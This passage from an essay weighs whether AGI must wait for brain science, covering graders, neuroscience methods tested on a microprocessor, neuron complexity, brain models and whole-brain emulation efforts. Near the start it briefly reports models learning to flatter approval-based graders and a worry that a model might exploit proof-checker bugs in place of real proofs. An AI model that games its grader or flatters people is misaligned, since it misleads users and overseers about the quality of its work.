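A grader can also be wrong. Nguyen cites Goodhart's law, which here means that once a score becomes a target, a system can learn to raise it without doing what it was meant to measure. When people's approval is the score, models learn to flatter them. Even proof checkers have had faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes many bugs found in Lean's checkers that year, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model do that without being asked, but he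 built a new checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof.

Most work has no such checker. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it. A program can pass every test and still be too untidy for anyone else to maintain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two judgement-based tasks from METR's November 2026 study. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

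Despite these weaknesses, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Scores also rose sixteenfold on the Remote Labor Index, which no automatic test grades. One reason may be that developers can also train a grader from examples. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. The grader reproduces people's mistakes, and the method works only where somebody can recognise a better answer. Where nobody can, it is not obvious that brain science would help, because a complete account of how a scientist's neurons behave would not by itself reveal which research topics will succeed.

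### Progress without a theory of intelligence

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to explain how AI could advance so far while its researchers still disagree about what intelligence is. He argues that modern AI has relied mainly on reliable performance, rather than on clear concepts or scientific understanding. Aircraft designers start from a theory of flight and then test their machines, but AI developers often use tests in place of a theory. They can do this because the same score that measures a system can also be used to improve it, which is rarely possible in medicine or physics. He thinks AGI may depend less on a scientific theory than on "arranging the conditions for it to arise".

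Nguyen thinks this is unhealthy for the field. Without a theory, developers cannot predict when a network will fail. Image classifiers, for example, have recognised cows much less reliably on a beach than on grass, because most of the cows in their training pictures stood on grass. He also thinks tests are a poor substitute for understanding when the aim is to ensure a powerful system never does something catastrophic, since no set of tests can cover every situation the system might meet.

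## How much of the brain is understood

Premise 4 of the waiting argument is that scientists' understanding of the brain grows slowly. Judging that requires deciding what counts as understanding a brain. A neurologist who can tell from a patient's speech which part of the brain a stroke damaged understands something important about brains, but that knowledge would not help an engineer build one.

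David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, separated three levels at which a person can understand a system that processes information. An adding circuit on a computer chip shows all three:

- **The problem.** The circuit adds two numbers.
- **The procedure.** It works from right to left, adds the digits in each column and carries a 1 when necessary. In the first column of a binary sum, the digit to write down is A XOR B and the carry is A AND B.
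- **The physical mechanism.** Transistors switch currents on and off, and their wiring makes them act as the gates that the procedure needs.

Knowing one level doesn't guarantee knowing the others. An abacus solves the same problem with beads, and a person could trace every wire in the circuit without noticing that it adds. Premise 3 therefore requires very different amounts of brain science depending on the level. Someone building a machine with human abilities needs to know the problem and some procedure that solves it. They may not need to know the brain's mechanism, because, as McCulloch and Pitts showed, many different networks can produce the same behaviour.

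### Neuroscience tried out on a chip

Neuroscientists don't know how the brain works, so they can't easily check whether their methods give the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand at all three levels. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run old video games.

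Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviours. They simulated the chip running each game for ten seconds. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so they studied the chip as the games started up.

Jonas and Kording first tried a lesion study, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 more it stopped only one. Each of those 186 does a small part of some general job, such as adding, and only one game happened to depend on it during those ten seconds. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that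 the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

Some neurons in the visual cortex fire most when the eye sees a line at a particular angle, and neuroscientists say that such a neuron is tuned to that angle. To look for tuning in the chip, Jonas and Kording counted a transistor's switch from off to on as a pulse, and compared how often each transistor pulsed with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn. A few transistors pulsed much more often at a certain brightness. But none of the five they singled out is directly related to brightness, and the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

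For connectivity, Jonas and Kording used an algorithm that sorts parts into types by how they connect to other parts. It found real patterns in one region of the chip, where one group consisted of transistors that hold stored bits and two others consisted mostly of NOT gates. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups gave little idea of how the chip runs a program. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. This method correctly detected that the registers (small stores for numbers in use) affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. During Pitfall, it failed to detect that the accumulator also affects the registers.

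When they averaged transistor switching across a region of the chip, the result looked a lot like a recording from a real brain, with waves of different frequencies in different places. In the chip, these waves are a by-product of the computation and carry almost no information about the computation's purpose.

An engineering student would explain the 6502 as a chip that repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. None of the analyses produced this explanation. Most matched parts of the chip with something an observer could see or name from outside, such as which game was running, but those parts do jobs that every game shares. The games differ in their programs, which are stored in memory rather than in the chip's wiring. Jonas and Kording thought better theories would have helped most, because someone who already knew that processors contain adders could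 have looked for one.

### Whether the chip is a fair test

A method that fails on the chip might still work on a brain, because the two differ in important ways. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains are slower than processors, work on far more things at once, use continuous signals and evolved. A neuron typically has hundreds or thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. Brains can also survive the loss of many single neurons, whereas nearly half the chip's transistors were essential to every game.

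"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" argues that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should have made the chip easier to understand. The chip has one kind of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It has no randomness, and the experimenters could record and alter every part of it, which nobody can do with a mammal's brain. Brains also have rhythms and parts that change what they do, and these were among the features that misled the analysis of the chip.

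The reply is good enough to shift the burden of proof, but the experiment does not show that neuroscience fails on brains. Jonas and Kording applied the methods with almost no hypothesis about what the chip was doing, whereas neuroscientists often have a hypothesis about the system they study. In the 1990s, for example, theorists proposed that an animal keeps track of which way it is facing with a ring of neurons. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits those further off, so that a single patch of activity survives and moves round the ring as the animal turns. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman observed such a patch moving round a ring-shaped part of a fly's brain. Neuroscientists understand that system at all three of Marr's levels, and they reached that understanding much as Jonas and Kording recommended, by starting with a theory and looking for evidence of it.

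Nobody fully understands a whole nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet Jain and Lichtman, who map brains, write in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that a grand synthesis of the worm's genes, wiring and behaviour "has been elusive".

### Neurons that do more than a gate

The model neurons of McCulloch and Pitts either fire or don't. Real neurons also send signals that vary continuously in strength and pattern, and some use electrical currents instead of chemicals. Even a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that signals when the body has stretched too far, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI is nothing like a brain and that's OK* (2025).

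One sign that neurons are more than gates involves XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A simple unit that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold t cannot compute XOR. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t must be above 0. It must fire when only one input is 1, whichever input that is, so each weight must be at least t. The two weights then add up to at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, although XOR should output 0.

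In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues found that a single human neuron might be able to compute XOR, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both. They recorded from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, in pieces of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. Some dendrites produced an electrical pulse that was largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger it, and shrank as the input grew. If each of two inputs is just strong enough to trigger the pulse alone, the dendrite responds to either one but hardly at all to both together. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated XOR in a computer model of the cell that included these pulses, but not in a living neuron, and nobody knows how much the brain uses this ability.

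In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the complexity of a neuron in another way. They fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when it would fire. The networks needed between five and eight layers of units, each feeding the next, to imitate the neuron well. One successful network had 896 units, in seven layers of 128. Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecular channels that open only when a chemical signal arrives while the voltage around them is already raised. When the researchers removed those receptors from the simulation, a network with one layer between input and output was enough.

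The number of layers also depends on the kind of network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues imitated the same simulated cell with a purpose-built unit that keeps a fading memory of recent inputs. The unit had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the deep network had millions.

These findings make the brain harder to describe and increase the computation needed to simulate it. At 896 units per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need about 77 trillion units. But the findings give no reason to think that a brain does something no computer can do, since in both studies a computer imitated the neurons. A dendrite can compute XOR, but so can four NAND gates. Continuous signals don't change this much either, because neurons are noisy, and past a certain point extra decimal places would make less difference than the noise. Researchers have not settled the separate question of whether "computing"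 is a good description of what brains do. Two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated it in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026).

### Twelve years of predictions

In November 2014 leading neuroscientists published *The Future of the Brain*, a book of essays about where their field was going, and invited readers to check it a decade later. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault did so in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), and found that the authors who promised data had mostly been right. The Allen Institute in Seattle has, as planned, catalogued how neurons differ in their genes, shapes and electrical behaviour, how brain areas connect, and how neurons respond to sights and sounds. Anyone can download the results. The Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain, fared badly.

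Mineault explains the successes by arguing that a detailed plan with a budget and an organisation behind it can usually achieve its goals. He also thinks that the builders of new tools did well by identifying what was worth measuring, even when researchers ended up measuring it with a different method from the one proposed. Turning discoveries into treatments is still hard. Methods of analysis are mostly similar to those of 2014, which matters because Jonas and Kording thought analysis was what held the field back.

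Neural recording has improved along the kind of exponential curve that Kurzweil liked. Ian Stevenson and Kording reported in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. According to *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026), the trend has continued, and recording with light has sped it up. At the original rate, going from 1,000 neurons to all 86 billion would take about 185 years. But the chip experiment had complete data from the start and still did not lead to an explanation, so the recording trend can't be used to predict when scientists will understand the brain.

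Premise 4 is therefore partly right. Neuroscientists are collecting data quickly and often on schedule, but they have been much slower to explain large parts of the brain, and no one has found a good way to measure how much is left to explain.

### Models that predict without explaining

Some researchers hope AI will turn the data into understanding. A foundation model is a large network that learns to predict a broad collection of data and that people can then adapt to particular tasks. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models of human or mouse brains in 2026, and the teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in them. In November, Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity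 will also help explain it, and whether an explanation must include the body.

*Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* recounts Mineault's argument for building "digital twins", computer models of brains on which neuroscientists can try out experiments and form hypotheses. At the same meeting, the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias pointed out that researchers can run unlimited experiments on a digital twin. They could also analyze the twin with the methods AI researchers use to study how language models work.

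These models predict well in some respects. One trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice predicts how neurons in other mice will respond to kinds of images it was not trained on. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts brain scans of people watching and listening to things. For a group of people it was not trained on, its prediction matches the group's average response better than most members' own scans do. However, The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* gives the correlation between the model's predictions and the group's measured activity as about 0.4 on the cleanest data. That accounts for only 16% of the variation, although some of the rest is noise in the scans that no model could predict.

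*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that better predictions will lead to explanations. For more than a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of planets well using Ptolemy's system, which was false. In that system, planets move on circles attached to other circles. Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, sometimes did well even when researchers withheld the task description, because it relied on patterns in the sequence of choices, which is not how a person decides.

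A network can predict a system's behavior accurately without learning the laws that govern it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits with Newton's laws and trained a network to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were very accurate, but when they adapted it to calculate the gravitational forces, it gave nonsense, with a different law of gravity for different parts of the data. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that such a network can track points of light in the sky but cannot help anyone send a rocket to the Moon. Since the network failed to learn Newton's law, one of the simplest in science, there is little reason to expect a network to find the brain's principles just because it predicts brain activity.

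Jain and Lichtman would reply that the brain may have no principles as tidy as Newton's. Evolution has filled it with accidents and makeshift solutions, so they doubt that people working by hand will find a simple explanation. They propose redefining understanding as the ability to simulate a circuit's activity, predict what happens when someone silences neurons or cuts connections, and generate realistic wiring diagrams. Serre and Pavlick think that even a simulation indistinguishable from the real thing would not by itself explain anything.

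Much of this disagreement is about a word, but Jain and Lichtman's test of silencing neurons addresses a more important question, which is whether a model has the causes right. A model can predict ordinary recordings by picking up patterns in them, but it usually has to get the causes right to predict the effect of a change. Hundreds of models predict neurons in a monkey's visual cortex about equally well, and related experiments have begun to separate them. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes how Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues used leading models to design images that would drive a neuron to each of 11 chosen firing rates, some far outside its usual range. The models differed in how well they could control the neuron.

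Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's laboratory at Columbia University uses a similar method with people. On ordinary handwritten digits, every model and nearly every person gives the right answer, so the results can't show which model works the way people do. The researchers design ambiguous images that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) quotes Kriegeskorte as hoping that this will help decide between theories of how the brain computes.

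### Whether AI is speeding neuroscience up

AI has made some of the work faster. The first wiring diagram of *C. elegans* took about ten years because researchers had to trace neurons by hand through thousands of microscope images. By 2021 researchers had finished eight more in two years, which Jain and Lichtman count as a fortyfold speedup. They credit both better microscopes and automation, and say that neural networks have since taken over much of the tracing.

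AI research also gives neuroscientists ideas to test. Researchers can make a language model turn "good" into "bad" by adding a particular set of numbers to its internal activity, and the same numbers turn other words into their opposites. Serre and Pavlick suggest looking for the same mechanism in human brains. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) proposes using AI models much as biologists use flies and mice, disturbing and altering one system to learn about another.

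It is less clear that explanations are arriving faster. Experiments on living brains still take months or years, and a model that nobody understands can leave neuroscientists with both the model and the brain to explain. If AI speeds up this work, premise 4 will become less true, but that would be an odd way to defend the waiting argument, because AI would have become useful to brain science before anyone could use brain science to specify it.

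### How a brain learns and what it has learned

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that people who expect brain science to take centuries usually have in mind a much bigger job than building AI requires. He distinguishes the brain's learning procedure from what the brain has learned with it. Developers can build a language model without knowing what most of its weights do, because they wrote the code that trains it. Byrnes argues that someone who knew how the cortex learns could similarly build a machine that learns as well, without knowing how any adult's brain stores the rules of chess or the taste of coffee.

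He estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning it starts with nothing useful stored in it. Most of the rest is in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks produce instincts and basic drives.

The brain's learning procedure probably contains far less information than what a brain has learned, because the procedure develops from a genome much too small to list the brain's connections. Myers's objection to Kurzweil still applies, though, because a short set of instructions can be hard to understand.

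Byrnes also thinks AI builders can skip much of the brain's mechanism. His example is a cluster of about 30 neurons that keeps a crab's or lobster's stomach muscles moving in rhythm. Biologists have studied it for decades and know its wiring, but they are still struggling with the details of how it works. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified form of the circuit, and more than 400,000 of them, with very different settings, produced a realistic rhythm. A programmer can write a rhythm in a line of code without knowing which settings the lobster uses.

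If Byrnes is right, premise 3 requires much less than it seems to. AGI developers would need to understand only the brain's learning procedure and perhaps some of its drives, so slow progress toward a complete account of the human brain would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

One serious objection to this comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argued in 2019 that animals owe most of their abilities to evolved wiring and only a little to clever learning. A foal walks within hours of birth, before it has had time to learn much. If human brains also start with a lot of useful structure, a machine that copied only their learning procedure would need far more experience than a child does. Byrnes can attribute some of this structure to the brainstem, and AGI doesn't need a foal's instincts, but neither point answers the objection if the cortex itself starts out well prepared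 for language or for reasoning about other people.

How the cortex learns may also be hard to study separately from what it has learned, because recordings from an adult's cortex reflect both, and a newborn's behaviour is mostly instinct. Neuroscientists also can't safely ignore the mechanism, because how a synapse changes may depend on the kind of dendritic pulses that Gidon and colleagues found.

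Byrnes guessed that the remaining work might take a few decades, but admitted that this was a gut feeling and that many neuroscientists disagree. Neuroscientists know several ways a synapse can become stronger or weaker, but they have not worked out how the brain determines which synapses to change after it makes a mistake.

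## Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole-brain emulation means running a detailed computer copy of a particular brain. Its makers would need to measure all the relevant parts of the brain and know how each kind of part behaves. They could then build the parts in software and connect them as in the original. If the copy were accurate enough, it would think as the original did, even if its makers had no theory of thought. Allen and Greaves called this approach duplication and did not expect it to work by 2045.

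*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a program a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation if it also produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might copy the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

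*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides brain emulation into scanning and "functionalization". Scanning a brain is like reading the weights of an artificial network. Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change, which is more like getting the code that runs the network.

### What a copyist has to measure

Zanichelli and colleagues discuss five kinds of measurement that an emulation probably needs:

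| What to measure | How researchers do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, image them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice | People have to correct the tracing software's mistakes |
| Connection strengths | Stimulate one cell and record from another, or estimate the strength from the synapse's size | Direct tests cover few pairs of cells |
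| Cell properties | Record the voltage of single cells, or label the molecules in preserved tissue | Electron microscope images show few molecules |
| Chemical signals | Engineer neurons to make proteins that glow when a certain signal is present | Sensors exist for only a few of the hundreds of signals |
| Changes with learning | Record from the same animal over days or weeks | Mapping the wiring destroys the brain, so nobody can map one brain before and after it learns |

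Researchers also need recordings from living brains to estimate the values they cannot measure directly and to check the finished copy. Nobody yet knows which of these details a good copy could leave out.

### The worm

*The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists attempts to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans* from about 1997, at the University of Oregon, Sony and Hiroshima University. OpenWorm, a community project, followed in 2011. Its model can crawl but does not yet find food or learn. In 2024 researchers in Beijing released BAAIWorm, whose simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. The model covers 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons and doesn't learn either. The researchers could check their models of single neurons against electrical recordings for only five cells, and they set the properties of the rest by grouping similar neurons.

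The worm's 1986 wiring diagram lists about 5,000 chemical synapses, but not how strongly each one acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured some of this directly by activating neurons in the worm's head with light and recording how the others responded. Their atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not flow as the wiring diagram would predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry such signals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm has included them.

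Critics of emulation often cite the worm, since nobody has copied even its tiny nervous system in four decades. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record from. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings capture about half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third when it moves freely. This is a fair explanation of the delay, but it also confirms that knowing the wiring was not enough to copy the nervous system.

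### The fly

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal’s brain* reports that a team of 287 researchers at 76 institutions published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain in October 2024, with more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its errors.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model in the same year. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total as time passes, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is:

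strength = sign × number of synapses × w

The sign is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. The constant w is the same for the whole brain and was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then tested the model's predictions by activating, silencing or recording neurons in real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases. It also led them to find that one type of taste neuron inhibits feeding. This is impressive for a model with a single fitted number, but the tests mainly covered two simple behaviours, feeding and cleaning the antennae. The model neurons stay silent until somebody stimulates them, and their connections never change, so the model cannot learn.

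Janne Lappalainen and colleagues instead used training to fill in the missing numbers. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, with wiring taken from microscope images. They then trained the whole circuit to detect motion in film clips, which adjusted properties such as how quickly each type of cell responds. The trained model cells behaved like real ones in several known ways, including responding more strongly to movement in one direction. To train the model this way, the researchers had to know what the circuit was for, which is easier for motion detection than for most of the brain.

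In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and it released a video of a brain model controlling a virtual fly's body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the fly walks and grooms itself but cannot form a memory. Nexithon also says the fly's behaviour is 91% accurate, but that figure probably comes from Shiu's tests of feeding and grooming circuits, which did not use a virtual body.

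Two weeks later, another group put a worm's brain in a fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network that turned the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked much like a real fly. Jekely Lab's *On connectome-body models, hype and what we can learn from simple circuits* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". So when a trained network connects the brain to the body, a realistic walk is poor evidence that the brain is an accurate copy.

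Later in 2026 the Janelia research campus in Virginia and Google released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map covers about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord that carries commands towards the muscles. Programmers soon released demonstrations of it playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. He concluded that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement, and that "we have not uploaded flies". The programmer behind the Beat Saber demonstration, for example, said that it had learned one music track and made little use of what the fly saw.

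One hobbyist has connected the map to a webcam and a small walking machine, whose movements feed back into the model's sense of balance. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) reports that on a consumer graphics card the model runs about one and a half times as fast as a real fly's brain, so a lack of computing power is clearly not what prevents an accurate copy of a fly.

### The mouse

The MICrONS project, whose results came out in April 2025, mapped one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. Researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. According to the Allen Institute, one of the project's partners, the work took seven years, and researchers located half a billion synapses and traced about four kilometres of axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. Proofreading was far from complete,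 since by January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of just over 1,700 axons in a volume with about 120,000 neurons.

The dataset is valuable mainly because it combines wiring and activity from the same cells. Nobody can record from all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain at once, since light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Anyone copying a brain will therefore have to predict what most of its neurons do from their structure and molecules. Holler and colleagues provided some evidence that this can work in 2021, when they found that the size of a synapse in the mouse's cortex reliably predicts its strength. Finding similar relationships for the other properties of neurons would require experiments that nobody has yet done on a large scale.

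### The Human Brain Project

The most expensive attempt to simulate a mammal's brain, the Human Brain Project, started without such data. It was a successor to the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in Switzerland in 2005. In 2009, Mineault recalls, Markram promised a TED audience that if Blue Brain succeeded, he would send a hologram of an emulated brain to speak to them in ten years. The European Union backed the Human Brain Project in 2013. It was to last ten years and cost about a billion euros, and more than 100 institutions joined. Its most prominent aim was to build large simulations of rodent and human brains.

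Within a year, in July 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission that criticised the project's aims and management and threatened a boycott. The leadership had cut research on cognition from the project's core. Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project shifted towards shared databases and software. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a research platform called EBRAINS and a detailed atlas of the human brain, but it did not produce a neuron-by-neuron copy of a human brain.

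Blue Brain continued separately and built a model of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team had no complete wiring map, so they placed computer-generated neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements. This produced one possible cortex with realistic statistics rather than a copy of any actual rat's. Mineault quotes a reviewer of a recent paper from the collaboration, who found the results solid but thought they could have been obtained with "a much smaller portion of the model". Mineault considers the plan too purely computational, because it depended on cellular details that the collaboration never intended to measure.

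### What a mouse or a human would cost

The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Google has since released a tracing program that, according to Schons, cuts proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90–260 million. Laboratories can also now swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes and label molecules at the same time.

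The figures below come from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues. The computing estimates assume the simplest kind of model neuron.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Data from a full scan | about 1 million terabytes | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |
| First wiring map, at current equipment prices | $100 million to a few hundred million | about $100 billion |
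| Graphics chips to run the model | about 20 | about 20,000 |
| First convincing emulation | about $1 billion, in the 2030s | tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s |
| Possible delay beyond that | 10 years | 20 to 50 years |

Schons calls the dates and budgets for emulation optimistic and warns that costs could easily be ten times higher. His total for a human emulation is also lower than his estimate for the wiring map alone, so it relies on mapping becoming much cheaper. That could happen, since the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. But producing a human wiring map for a billion dollars would require a cost of about one cent per neuron.

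The computing power needed to copy a human brain depends on how much detail the copy needs. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. Current hardware is nearly enough for a copy made of simple model neurons. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, up to 120 times slower than a real brain. They had to guess its wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show a single cell. Running a model the size of a human brain is therefore much easier than getting the data needed to make it an accurate copy.

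### Whether a scan is useless without a theory of the parts

The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied illustrates Allen and Greaves's objection to copying. Its simulator did not depend on knowing what each part was for, because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor behaves. Nobody knows how a neuron behaves in the same detail.

The usual reply is that a modeller can choose a general formula for a neuron and fit its unknown numbers to data. The fly models support this. Shiu's team fitted one number for a whole brain, and Lappalainen's team fitted properties for each type of cell rather than for each of 45,000 cells. If neurons of the same type behave alike, a human brain might also need far fewer separate measurements than it has neurons.

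But fitting takes a lot of data. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 time steps ahead, or some 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. More recordings may not be enough, because very different settings can produce the same activity, as in the simulations of the lobster's stomach rhythm. Experimenters can rule out wrong settings by switching neurons on and off and checking the effects, but they can't do this for every neuron in a large brain.

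Learning is the hardest part to copy. A copy that could not form new memories would lack an important part of human intelligence, so it must include the rules by which synapses change. Neuroscientists do not know these rules yet. Using them would not require a full theory of learning, because a program could apply them at each synapse without anyone knowing why they work.

Emulation therefore requires less understanding of thought than other routes to AGI, but much more neuroscience. In Marr's terms, someone copying a brain can ignore the problem it solves and the procedure it uses, but has to know the physical mechanism in detail. The developers of language models didn't need to know any of the three. Progress also depends on funding, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Schons doubts that AI will greatly speed up the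 whole process, because much of the work is handling living or preserved tissue, at a pace limited by the chemistry.

Premises 3 and 4 of the waiting argument come closest to being true for brain copying. But a long wait for a copied human brain would delay AGI only if every other way of building it failed.

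## What AI has taken from neuroscience

If AI's biggest advances came out of brain research, the next ones may have to as well, which would support premise 3 of the waiting argument. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience" and that each one turned a specific finding about brains into an algorithm. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman (2024) concludes instead that the brain only loosely inspired AI researchers, and that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience.

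Showing that neuroscience has inspired AI is not enough to support Premise 3. Engineers can use facts about brains that scientists have known for decades, and they have to wait for neuroscience only if a technique depends on something brain researchers have not yet found. So the order in which the discovery and the technique appeared matters as much as the technique's resemblance to a brain.

### Adjustable connections

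The model neurons of McCulloch and Pitts had fixed connections, so their networks could not learn. In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb guessed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them gets stronger. Physiologists first saw this strengthening, called long-term potentiation, in 1966 and published a full account in 1973.

In 1958 Rosenblatt, who had trained as a psychologist, described the perceptron, a network that learns by changing its weights. In the simplest version, a unit that gives the right answer keeps its weights. If it should have fired and didn't, the weight of each active input goes up, and if it fired when it shouldn't have, those weights go down. Hebb's rule doesn't take into account whether an answer is right, so Rosenblatt took the general idea from theories of the brain but worked out the procedure himself.

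The largest thing AI has taken from neuroscience is still the general idea that a network stores information in the weights of its connections. The Transmitter's essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* puts this idea first among AI's borrowings, though it otherwise stresses how far the two fields have drifted apart.

McCulloch and Pitts also influenced ordinary computers. Their paper was the only work von Neumann cited in his 1945 report on how to build one. But in 1937 Shannon had already shown how to design logic circuits from relays, without drawing on neuroscience.

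### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which recognise images, are the best example of a specific idea that AI took from neuroscience. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to a line at a certain angle in a certain place, while others, called complex cells, responded to such a line anywhere in a small region. They proposed that a complex cell gets its input from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different places.

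In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this scheme into a program called the neocognitron. Its layers alternated between units that detected a pattern and units that tolerated small shifts in the pattern's position. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits from American envelopes.

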